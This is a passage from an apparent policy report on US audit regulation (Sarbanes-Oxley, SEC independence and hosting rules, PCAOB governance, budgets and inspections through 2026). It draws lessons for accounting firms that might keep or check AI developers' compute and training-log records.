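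Warning that a company may not survive the next year is a harder test of an auditor's independence, because the warning can scare off the company's lenders. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 financially distressed companies and found no significant link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to issue that warning. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts for 1995 to 2000. Fees for systems design and internal audit, two of the services Congress banned, did not predict corrections. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor knew them better.

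The law professor Roberta Romano reviewed 25 studies of non-audit services and audit quality in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She found that 19 did not support the ban on those services, including 15 that found no connection between the services and audit quality. The evidence on ordinary audits supports her conclusion.

The statistical evidence is much weaker on rare disasters. Suppose heavy consulting fees double the yearly chance of an Enron-sized failure, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. In a sample of 3,000 companies, half of them with heavy fees, we would expect 3 failures in a year among the companies with heavy fees and 1.5 among the rest. No statistical test could distinguish that difference from chance, although doubling the number of Enron-sized failures would be very costly.

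The studies also do little to test the effect of the audit fee itself. Hyeesoo Chung and Sanjay Kallapur (2003) compared each client's fees with the revenue of the audit firm, and of the local office, for 1,871 clients of the five largest firms, and found no significant link between these ratios and accruals. But every company in these samples chose and paid its own auditor, so the researchers could not compare these audits with audits that someone else bought. For an accounting firm that keeps compute records, that comparison matters more than whether the firm also sells tax advice.

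### How long auditors must keep their papers

Section 802 of the Act created two crimes. One, now section 1519 of the federal criminal code, is knowingly destroying, altering or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation. It carries up to 20 years in prison and applies even when the person acts in "contemplation" of an investigation that has not begun. Section 1519 does not use the word "corruptly", over which the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction, but prosecutors must still prove an intent to obstruct.

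Section 1519 also covers any "tangible object". The Supreme Court narrowed that phrase in *Yates v. United States* (2015), the case of a fisherman who had undersized grouper thrown overboard after an officer told him to keep them apart until he reached port. The four justices in the lead opinion read the phrase to mean objects that people use to record or preserve information, which excluded the fish. A hard drive containing training logs would qualify.

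The other crime, in section 1520, applies only to auditors of issuers, who must keep their audit papers for five years. A knowing and wilful breach carries up to ten years in prison. According to an accounting textbook on Pressbooks, section 103 directs the PCAOB to make auditors keep these papers for at least seven years. In 2003 the SEC adopted the same period in its own rule on audit records.

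The SEC's rule covers e-mails and memos as well as formal papers, if they contain "conclusions, opinions, analyses, or financial data" about the audit. Auditors must also keep material that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, which would have required Andersen to keep Carl Bass's objections to Enron's accounting. But the SEC explained that firms could still discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. Some of what Andersen shredded was probably material of this kind, and a firm could discard it today if it foresaw no investigation.

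In 2004 the PCAOB added a standard for what the audit file must contain. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to tell from the file what the team did, what evidence it found, who did the work and when. The team had 45 days after issuing its report to complete the file. The board has since cut this to 14 days, starting with the larger firms' audits of fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2024. After the deadline, nobody may remove anything, and anyone who adds a paper must record the date, their name and the reason.

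A custodian of compute records would need much the same rule, because a log that its keeper can edit without detection is poor evidence. The rule also needs enforcement. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million after its staff altered audit papers to mislead inspectors and gave false testimony about it.

These rules protect the auditor's file but not the client's records. An auditor who checks 30 chips out of 1,000 has to document that test, but does not have to preserve the purchase and transfer papers for the other 970. The rules also do not cover a contract to store training logs, because storing logs is not an audit of anyone's accounts. A law or contract for compute records would have to set its own retention period and penalties.

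### Who can demand the papers

The leading case on access began with a tax inquiry into the oil company Amerada Hess. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued a summons for the files of its auditor, Arthur Young, which later merged into EY. Those files included the auditor's estimates of how much more tax Amerada might owe if the IRS challenged its returns, which showed where the returns were weakest. Amerada told Arthur Young to refuse. An appeals court protected the estimates, reasoning that clients would stop speaking frankly to their auditors if the IRS could read them.

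The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser, but an auditor who certifies public accounts "assumes a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". A company that hides facts from its auditor risks a qualified opinion, so it still has a reason to be frank.

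Burger called the auditor a "public watchdog", but the public has no right to read what the auditor finds. Under the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, an accountant "shall not disclose any confidential client information without the specific consent of the client". The code makes exceptions for a valid subpoena or summons, for other legal duties and for reviews of the firm's own work. The SEC, the PCAOB, the IRS, a grand jury or a party to a lawsuit can therefore get audit papers, but a shareholder can't get them just by asking the auditor.

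Auditors seldom have a duty to report wrongdoing to regulators unasked. Under a 1995 law, an auditor who finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts must report it to the company's managers and directors. If they do nothing, the company must tell the SEC, or the auditor must do so if the company doesn't. This duty would not apply to an undeclared training run that broke a safety law but didn't make the accounts wrong.

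If an accounting firm held a developer's training logs, a US agency with subpoena power could obtain them over the developer's objection, but a foreign treaty partner would find it much harder. The developer could solve this by consenting in advance, in a contract that names who may see which records and under what conditions. Without such a contract, the firm would have a professional duty not to disclose anything.

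### When keeping a client's records breaks independence

SEC Rule 2-01 sets out when an auditor counts as independent. Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* reproduces the rule's opening, which requires independence "both in fact and in appearance". The services the rule forbids include "operating, or supervising the operation of, the audit client's information system", unless it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to test the results when auditing the accounts.

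That exception would be hard to use for a chip registry, because chips are among a developer's most valuable assets and an auditor would normally test the list of them. It is less clear whether the exception would cover training logs, but an auditor might use them to check the developer's reported spending on cloud computing.

Rule 2-01 also bars an auditor from performing "any decision-making, supervisory, or ongoing monitoring function for the audit client". That ban could cover the embedded auditors that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes if they came from the firm that audits the developer's accounts. The firm would need to show that it was monitoring the developer on behalf of outsiders, not doing part of management's job.

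The SEC enforces these limits. In 2019 PwC agreed to pay more than $7.9 million to settle charges that it had, among other things, helped design and implement software for an audit client's financial reporting. The SEC said the firm had described the project as audit work.

The AICPA's rule on "hosting services" applies even more directly to custody. The institute adopted it in 2017 as more firms began to store clients' files online, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. *How data-hosting services affect independence* (Journal of Accountancy, 2017) explains that safeguarding the information a company uses to run its business is a job for its managers, so an auditor who takes over that job is acting as part of management.

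Under the rule, as JD Supra reproduces it, an accountant hosts by "taking custody of or storing an attest client's data or records" if the client's own records "are otherwise incomplete". Acting as the only host of a client's information system, or providing its backup or electronic security, also counts. An attest client is one for whom the firm vouches for something. AAFCPAs' *Hosting Service and Auditor Independence* (2019), a notice from an accounting firm to its clients, lists as attest services financial audits, service organisation controls reports and "agreed-upon procedures", in which the accountant performs specific checks and reports the results. The AICPA's position is that no other safeguard can restore independence lost through hosting.

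Suppose a developer finishes the 90-day training run from the earlier example and asks the firm that audits its accounts to look after the log of 21.6 million chip-hours and the forty saved model states.

| Arrangement | Hosting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor holds the only complete log | Yes | The developer's own records have a gap |
| The developer keeps everything, and the auditor copies the parts it tested | No | The copies support the auditor's own work |
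| The developer keeps everything but relies on the auditor's copy if its servers fail | Yes | The auditor has become the backup |
| Both hold complete copies, and the auditor promises a regulator to keep its set for ten years | Unclear | The developer's records are complete, but the auditor has taken on a duty to store them |
| A firm that does no attest work for the developer holds everything | No | The hosting rule does not apply |

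A compute custodian would most likely want the fourth arrangement, because a second complete copy would expose any later tampering by the developer. *‘Hosting Services’ tips* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019) says the auditor is probably hosting if the client could not change providers without contacting it. This arrangement doesn't meet that test, because the developer has its own copy and could switch without contacting the auditor. But the *Journal*'s 2017 article treats accepting responsibility for custody as the deciding factor, and here the auditor has accepted it. One could answer that the auditor owes this duty to the regulator and is not managing the data on the developer's behalf. The AICPA wrote the rule for ledgers and leases, so a firm would be wise to ask it for a ruling before signing.

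Auditors also don't ordinarily store clients' records for long. *Is Your CPA Firm Truly Independent?* (Zhang, 2019), a legal briefing for non-profit agencies, advises auditors to return original records when the work ends, or at least once a year if it continues. AAFCPAs removes clients' files from its online portal within 120 days.

A firm can avoid the problem by giving up the attest work. AICPA & CIMA's *3 FAQs on the hosting services ethics interpretation* (2019) confirms that accountants who host data for a client need not be independent if they do no attest work for it. But that firm could not give a formal opinion on whether the developer's records were true, so the developer would need one firm to keep the records and another to check them.

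### The changes of 2020 and the review of 2026

The SEC (2020) loosened several parts of Rule 2-01. Suppose a private equity fund owns a chip distributor and a software company. Before the change, the distributor's auditor generally had to treat both companies as its audit client, so it could not sell the software company services banned for audit clients. Now it can, unless both companies are large enough to matter to the fund. The SEC also stopped counting some student loans and small consumer debts against an auditor's independence, and gave companies time to fix accidental conflicts after a merger.

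It also made listing on a stock market easier. An auditor used to have to meet the SEC's independence rules for every year of accounts in a US company's first filing, often three. Since the change, it has to meet them only for the latest year, as long as it followed the profession's own rules in the earlier ones. A developer whose auditor had done work that only the SEC forbids could therefore end that work and go public after one year of meeting the SEC's rules.

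Financial Executives International, an association for corporate finance chiefs, argued that the changes allowed relationships unlikely to affect an auditor's judgment and focused attention on real threats. This argument is persuasive for a junior auditor's student loan. Two of the five SEC commissioners, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, objected that the changes gave auditors more discretion to judge their own independence. Their objection is strongest for sister companies, because the audit firm helps decide whether a company is large enough to matter and earns consulting fees if it is not.

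In 2026 the SEC began a wider review. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, told a conference in May that the PCAOB could revise or drop the independence rules it had adopted as a temporary measure more than two decades earlier. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The board had taken those rules from the AICPA's code as it stood in 2003, so they never included the hosting rule. For a listed developer, the hosting rule would apply to the auditor through the AICPA's code, while the SEC would enforce its own ban on operating information systems.

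Hohl denies that he wants weaker rules, saying in June that "nothing could be further from the truth" (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He argues that a review is needed because private equity firms are buying into accounting firms, auditors and their clients are adopting AI, and large multinationals have too few auditors to choose from. One audit committee had told him that the independence rules left it no choice of auditor.

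Only four firms can audit the largest companies, and consulting work disqualifies some of them, so that complaint is hard to dismiss. Looser rules would give the company more choice, but by letting it hire an auditor with a conflict of interest. It could get the same choice, less conveniently, by buying its consulting elsewhere.

Any proposal for a new rule would come in 2027 at the earliest. In July Hohl set out three steps: update the staff's published guidance, bring the PCAOB's rules into line with the SEC's, and then possibly revise the SEC's own rules. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents firms that audit listed companies, summarises these steps in *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). It has told the PCAOB that it would support a project on independence.

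The SEC has moved faster on another part of the Act. Section 404(b) requires an auditor to test a company's internal controls, the routine checks that keep its figures right, such as a rule that two people must count the chips in a warehouse. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reports that corporate managers have long seen the requirement as a costly obstacle to going public. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026), the SEC proposed in May to exempt companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion, which would raise the threshold for the top category of company from $700 million.

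About 81 percent of companies would qualify for the exemption, but they account for only about 6.5 percent of the market's publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. The exemption would also cover every company, whatever its size, for its first five years of public reporting, compared with one year now. If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, an AI developer that lists in January 2027 could go until 2032 without an outside auditor testing its internal controls, even if it were worth a trillion dollars.

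## The creation of the PCAOB and who controls it

Until 2002, accountants in the United States largely regulated themselves. In 1977 the AICPA set up the SEC Practice Section, a membership group for firms that audited listed companies, and the Public Oversight Board (POB), an independent panel that oversaw the section on the public's behalf. The profession paid for both. Much of the PCAOB's design is a response to what went wrong with the POB.

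### Peer review and the Public Oversight Board

The section's main check on its members was peer review, in which an accounting firm hired another firm to test its quality controls. The reviewer looked at, for example, how the firm trained staff and whether a second partner checked difficult audits. A separate committee examined lawsuits that accused members of failed audits. About 1,200 firms belonged to the section near its end, according to the Public Oversight Board's last annual report (2002).

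Supporters credited peer review with major improvements, which is plausible for small firms that had never written down their procedures. It was a weaker check on the largest firms. Only another of the five largest firms had enough staff to review a firm of Andersen's size, and each of the five could expect a rival to review it in turn. Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review shortly before Andersen collapsed.

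Deloitte may not have been favoring a rival when it reviewed Andersen. Andersen had a unit of accounting experts and a system for rating risky clients, and a reviewer who looked for those controls would have found them. The controls failed because the Enron team overruled the experts, and a reviewer could learn that only by reading the team's correspondence. If Eisenberg and Macey are right that Andersen's audits were no worse than its rivals', a reviewer from one of those rivals would also have seen little that looked unusual.

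The POB's own weakness was that it depended on the SEC Practice Section for funding. In December 1999 the SEC asked the POB to examine whether the big firms were obeying the independence rules, after finding that people at PwC had invested in companies the firm audited. The POB planned special reviews of the eight largest firms. On May 3, 2000, the SEC Practice Section (2000) told the POB that it would not pay any invoice that included charges for these reviews.

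According to the Journal of Accountancy, the section's stated reason was that the POB, the SEC and the section should first agree on the scope of the reviews. The section represented the firms under review, so waiting for its agreement gave them a veto over that scope, though it is reasonable to ask what a review will cover before paying for it. James Schiro, the head of PwC, wanted the money restored. "Thwarting special reviews is contrary to the profession's interests," he said in Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008). PwC had already been through an investigation, so it had less to lose than the other firms.

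The SEC saved part of the project by negotiating a substitute program with the firms. In a letter to the POB that September, the SEC (2000) said it stepped in because several firms and the AICPA had cut off funding. In January 2002 the POB voted to disband in protest at SEC chairman Harvey Pitt's plan for a new private overseer, and it closed on May 1. The General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that year in *Accounting Profession* that the self-regulatory system "is broken".

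### What Congress put in its place

The GAO wanted a new body that was independent of accountants, had real authority over standards and discipline, and had enough money to do the work. Congress gave the PCAOB nearly all of this.

| | Before 2002 | Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The profession paid the POB and could refuse | Listed companies and, since 2010, brokers pay a compulsory fee |
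| Members | The AICPA created the POB | The SEC appoints five full-time members; exactly two must be present or former certified accountants |
| Coverage | Firms joined the AICPA's section | A firm must register before it may audit a listed company |
| Checks | A firm hired another firm to review it | Board staff inspect firms with over 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years |
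| Standards | The AICPA wrote the auditing standards | The board writes them and the SEC approves them |
| Discipline | The POB could not punish a firm | The board can fine firms and individuals, or bar them from auditing listed companies |

The clearest fix is the fee that funds the board. For 2026 the board is collecting $280.3 million from more than 8,400 listed companies, an average of about $33,000 each, though the largest pay far more. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a company whose payment is overdue.

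The limit on accountants prevents them from outvoting the other members, but still leaves two members who know how an audit works. If the chair is one of the two, he or she must have stopped practising at least five years before being appointed. No member may share in an accounting firm's profits, though the Act allows members to receive a fixed pension from one.

The board's power over audit firms comes from registration. The board can demand papers and testimony from a registered firm and suspend the firm if it refuses. The original Act allowed fines of up to $2 million against a firm for an ordinary violation and $15 million for a deliberate or reckless one. The board can also revoke a firm's registration, which would end its work for listed companies. That threat is credible against a small firm but much less credible against one of the Big Four, for the same reason that prosecutors settled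 with KPMG.

Congress put the board under the SEC's control rather than the profession's. The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and every rule, and hears appeals against its penalties. In October 2002 the SEC voted 3 to 2 to make William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, the board's first chairman. He had served on the audit committee of U.S. Technologies, a company under investigation for accounting irregularities. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, the SEC's chief accountant did not tell the commissioners about the company's problems before they voted, and vetting began only after the appointment. Webster and the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, both announced their resignations within three weeks of the vote.

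The board's authority is also limited to audits of listed companies and brokers. If an accounting firm counted a developer's chips for a regulator, the board would have no general power to inspect that work, even if the same firm audited the developer's accounts. A law on compute records would have to extend the board's powers or create another inspector.

### What the board must keep secret

The public part of an inspection report describes audits in which the firm gathered too little evidence, without naming the clients. Another part covers defects in the firm's quality controls, and the board must keep it secret if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. The board also keeps the papers it collects confidential. It may share them with the SEC, prosecutors and certain other regulators, but investors who sue an auditor cannot get them from the board. The list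 of audits that inspectors plan to examine is secret too, which is why the stolen list was valuable to KPMG.

Disciplinary cases stay secret until the firm settles or the board reaches a final decision. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said at a conference in March 2026 that accounting firms therefore try to "slow roll" them (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026).

Suppose inspectors find in 2027 that a firm skipped important tests on a client's 2026 accounts. If the firm settles quickly, investors might read about it in 2028. If it contests every step and then appeals to the SEC, which normally suspends the penalty while it considers the appeal, they might hear nothing until 2031, when the partner responsible might already have retired. Audit committees would keep hiring the firm for those three extra years without knowing about the case.

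There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Inspectors see clients' private business information, and firms will probably admit weaknesses more readily if the admission stays private. An accusation can also drive clients away before anyone has proved it, as Andersen's rapid collapse showed. But these reasons support withholding a client's data or an unproven suspicion better than they support keeping a contested case secret for years. The SEC has no duty of secrecy like this and routinely announces charges against auditors when it files them in court.

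A similar rule would cause more trouble for compute records. A regulator that relied on an accounting firm's check of a 90-day training run would need to know within weeks if the firm was under investigation for falsifying its work. By 2031 the developer would have trained and sold several later models.

### *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*

The board inspected Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, published criticisms of its audits and opened an investigation. In 2006 the firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a free-market group, sued to have the board declared unconstitutional. They argued that the SEC had no right to appoint the board's members, and that the Act gave the president too little control over people who exercised government power.

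The second argument concerned the president's power to remove officials. Under the Act, the SEC could remove a board member only for serious misconduct, such as wilfully breaking the law or abusing authority. The courts assumed that the president could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause. If the board enforced the law badly, the president could not remove its members himself, nor could he remove commissioners just for disagreeing with him about whether the members should be removed.

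The appeals court upheld the Act in 2008, but the Supreme Court partly reversed that ruling on June 28, 2010, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that two layers of protection from removal left the president unable to ensure that officials carried out the laws. The Court accepted the way the SEC appoints board members and struck down only the Act's limit on removing them. Since then, the SEC has been able to dismiss a board member at any time without giving a reason.

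The board's direction changed with the party in the White House in 2021 and again in 2025, which suggests that the SEC's power to remove board members matters a good deal. Justice Stephen Breyer had argued in dissent that this power added little, because the SEC already controlled the board through its budget, rules and penalties. *Corporate Self-Oversight* (The American Prospect, 2024) reports that William Duhnke, who chaired the board until 2021, cut its budget, removed the heads of its four main divisions and left the post of enforcement director empty for sixteen months. Gary Gensler, the SEC chairman under President Biden, dismissed Duhnke and appointed Erica Williams, who set a record for fines in her first year. Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman under President Trump.

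### The case for abolishing the board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and transferred its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it did not qualify for the fast-track process Republicans were using.

A former board member makes the most detailed case for such a transfer in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress must approve the funding of an ordinary agency, but the board levies a fee on companies that have no say in its spending. The board's budget rose 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, to more than that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees a derivatives market worth trillions of dollars, while the PCAOB oversees about 1,500 audit firms. Its chair is also its chief executive and the only member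 who can call a meeting, so the other four have few ways to check what the staff do.

The former member also argues that the board pursues trivial offences. About 27 percent of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 involved minor matters such as late forms. The former member says inspectors fault auditors for missing paperwork even when the accounts were right. Folding the board into the SEC would remove duplicate offices and put audit regulation under officials who answer to Congress.

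The complaint about concentrated power is hard to answer, since few people would accept the same arrangement at a listed company. The complaint about trivial cases is weaker. Those minor orders produced only 6 percent of the fines, so the board at least imposed its large penalties in other cases. The SEC has also always had to approve the board's budget. It allowed the increases under Gensler and made cuts under Atkins, which suggests that this power limits the board when the SEC's chairman wants to use it.

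Other critics think the board has been too lenient. The American Prospect cites a 2019 study by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which counted 808 seriously defective audits by the Big Four in the board's inspections since 2003. The board had brought only 18 enforcement cases over them, with $6.5 million in fines out of a possible $1.6 billion. Fines would reach about $1.6 billion only if the board imposed the maximum ordinary fine of $2 million for every defective audit, and no regulator would go that far. Even so, 18 cases is about 2 percent of the defective audits, and it is hard to believe that the other 98 percent deserved no penalty.

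The Prospect offers two explanations. Board staff may go easy on firms that have employed them or might hire them later, and regulators fear reducing the Big Four to three firms. Merging the board into the SEC would remove neither problem. The Prospect notes that the SEC's accounting office has regularly employed people from the Big Four.

Defenders of a separate board can also argue that the PCAOB exists to protect investors, while the SEC must also help companies raise money, which strict audits can make slower and more expensive. An SEC division would compete for staff and money with the SEC's other work, and Congress could shrink it in any budget year. The Big Four regularly lobby Congress, so the profession might regain some of the power over its overseer's funding that it had in 2000. The SEC might also have had to renegotiate the agreements under which the board inspects firms in other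 countries.

These are reasonable grounds for keeping a separate inspector with its own income, but they don't show that the PCAOB is independent. The SEC can already cut the PCAOB's income and replace its board members, and it did both in 2026.

### A new board and a smaller budget

On January 22, 2026, the SEC approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than in 2025. The budget cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52 percent and the other board members' pay by 42 percent. The fee on companies and brokers fell by 18.4 percent, to $306.0 million. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026).

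The saving on the fee itself is small. A cut of $68.9 million, spread over 8,400 listed companies, comes to at most about $8,200 each, while a big company's audit costs millions. Regulation costs companies more through the extra work that auditors do to meet the board's standards and then bill to them.

A week after the budget, the SEC replaced the PCAOB's leadership. Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026) lists the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members: Mark Calabria, a White House budget official; Kyle Hauptman, then chairman of the federal credit union regulator; and Steven Laughton. Only George Botic, the acting chairman, stayed on from the old board. Hauptman did not take his seat until August 10, according to *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026).

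Logothetis worked at EY for forty years and was the lead partner for several of its largest clients. He retired in 2019, so the five-year rule allowed him to take the chair. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* mentions that some politicians criticised the appointments. His experience answers one of the Cato article's complaints, that the people writing audit standards had seldom done an audit recently. But he also now leads the body that inspects EY and the rest of the Big Four.

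The new board soon turned to QC 1000, a standard that sets requirements for audit firms' quality controls. Williams's board had adopted it in 2024, to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB later postponed it by a year. At his first open meeting, Logothetis told staff to seek comments on the standard, and the board expected to ask which requirements were unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

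The board adopted amendments to its quality control standard, QC 1000, in September to "reduce compliance costs while maintaining the investor protection benefits", a phrase quoted in Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026). The SEC approved them on November 2, and the standard kept its revised starting date of December 15, 2026, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026).

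The standard matters partly because the board is considering inspections that focus on a firm's quality controls. The Cato article recommends this, and says the board should examine fewer individual audits at firms whose controls it has found effective. That would save money, and makes sense if good controls reliably produce good audits, but Andersen passed a peer review that also tested quality controls. PCAOB inspectors are better placed than Deloitte was in that review, because they don't work for a competitor that will be reviewed in turn. They would still need to read enough individual audit files to notice when a team was ignoring the controls.

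*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, as part of a wider restructuring. The closure would end investors' separate representation inside the organisation. A smaller organisation may not need a separate office for this, but someone else will have to put investors' case to the board.

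The board has approved a further budget cut, to $350 million for 2027. As of late November, the SEC still had to approve that budget, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. It would leave the board with about 12 percent less than it had in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

### Who brings cases against auditors

In March 2026 the SEC advertised for managers to lead a new "SOX Group" in its enforcement division, named after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The group would investigate and litigate violations of auditing standards, work that the PCAOB had largely done. The National Law Review article, by lawyers at Foley & Lardner, suggests that the SEC may be replacing the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors. It cites the board's smaller budget and Hohl's complaint about slow, secret cases.

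The SEC could do this part of the job better in one respect, because delay helps a firm less once the charges are public. But the SEC cut its enforcement staff in the year before the SOX Group appeared, and complicated audit cases take years of specialist work. In August it also named Timothy Zimmerman to lead a new Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). He had recently been deputy general counsel of RSM US, an accounting firm, so staff continue to move between auditors and their regulators at the SEC too.

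The PCAOB remains active in enforcement. Its fines in auditing cases fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, but were still above the average for the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. In November 2026 it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). This makes a complete transfer of enforcement to the SEC look less likely than it did in March, although the SEC could still take the largest cases.

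The board's new five-year plan directs its investigators toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That should mean fewer cases about late forms, but it could also mean less attention to an auditor who alters papers before an inspection, as Deloitte's Brazilian firm did, if nobody can show that investors lost money. An inspector of compute records could not use the same test, because a false training log might never cost an investor money.

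## What PCAOB inspections changed, and the dispute over Chinese audit papers

Most of the PCAOB's staff work on inspections. In 2024 they inspected 171 accounting firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits of listed companies, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Listed companies still choose and pay those firms, so the inspections are a long-running test of whether outside checks can make up for that conflict of interest. The inspectors could not inspect firms in mainland China for almost two decades.

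### How an inspection runs

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports on a review of 64 of the firm's audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. The firm has no say in which audits are selected. Inspectors picked 48 because something about the company or the audit suggested a higher risk of serious error, and 12 at random so that no audit team could count on being skipped. A separate team picked the other four to study particular topics, such as audit work that Deloitte had sent to offshore service centers. The PCAOB had announced beforehand that it would favor financial, property and technology companies that year.

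Inspectors concentrate on the areas of an audit where a mistake is likely or would matter most, rather than repeating the audit or reading all of it. At Deloitte, they reviewed revenue in 51 of the 64 audits and inventory in 22. They read the audit papers for those areas and interview the audit team. If the team can't satisfy them, they send the firm a "comment form" describing the problem, and the firm answers in writing. The firm later sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to contest it.

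Part I.A of the published report, the source of the headline figures, lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Deloitte had three such audits. In one, at a consumer goods company, the team tested no controls over the prices some business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. Part I.B covers other breaches of the auditing rules, and Part I.C independence. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls appear in Part II, which is confidential at first.

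A Part I.A deficiency does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB says it often can't tell whether they were, because its inspectors rely on the auditor's papers and the client's public filings and have no direct access to the client's books. An inspector who reviewed chip audits with the same limited access could find that an auditor had checked 3 chips when it should have checked 30, but not whether any chips were missing.

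### Deficiency rates

The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms. The figures come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) and the PCAOB's staff update, except the last, which is calculated from the firms' own counts (39 deficient audits out of 312).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
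|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 13% |

The Big Four's rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). For all the firms that the PCAOB inspects, the rate was 46 percent in 2023 and an estimated 39 percent in 2024. Small firms account for much of that. Among firms that are outside the global networks and that the board inspects only every three years, the estimate for 2024 was 61 percent. These averages give an audit of a tiny mining company the same weight as an audit of Apple, though the Big Four's clients make up about 80 percent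 of the stock market's value.

Inspectors favor risky audits, so none of these figures is the failure rate for all audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 30 of the risky audits and 45 of the other 900 are deficient, the true rate is 7.5 percent. Inspectors who read 48 of the risky audits and 12 chosen at random would expect to find about 15 deficient ones out of 60, a rate of 25 percent.

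Deloitte's results fit this pattern. Over the three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 21 of the 138 audits they selected for risk (15 percent) and in 3 of the 45 they selected in other ways (7 percent). Forty-five audits are too few to rule out chance, and in 2023 the two rates were identical. Deficiency rates can also be too low, because inspectors read only part of each audit and probably passed some that had faults in the parts they skipped. The PCAOB cautions against comparing firms or years, since the mix of audits changes.

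People who have served on the board disagree about how much a deficiency matters. One PCAOB board member said in the speech *The Moral Backbone of the Capital Markets* that 46 percent of the audits inspected in 2023 "should not have had the opinion issued". The former member who complained about paperwork in the Cato Institute article thinks the rates are inflated, because deficiencies rose while companies were correcting their accounts less often. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own body, makes a similar point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), noting that only one of the 312 audits in the 2025 inspections led to a correction.

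The critics are right that most deficient audits do no visible harm. But we would expect this even if the deficiencies were serious, because most companies' accounts are roughly right whether or not anyone checks them. Similarly, an auditor who looked at 3 chips instead of 30 would still give the correct answer at every honest data center. The shortfall would matter only at a dishonest one, where it might go unnoticed for years. Counting corrections also misses any errors that nobody has found.

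### The fall to 8 percent

The Big Four's improvement in 2025 was so large that some people doubt it. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that luck alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. The calculation rules out luck in which audits were picked for inspection, but it can't distinguish better audits from an easier selection or more lenient inspectors.

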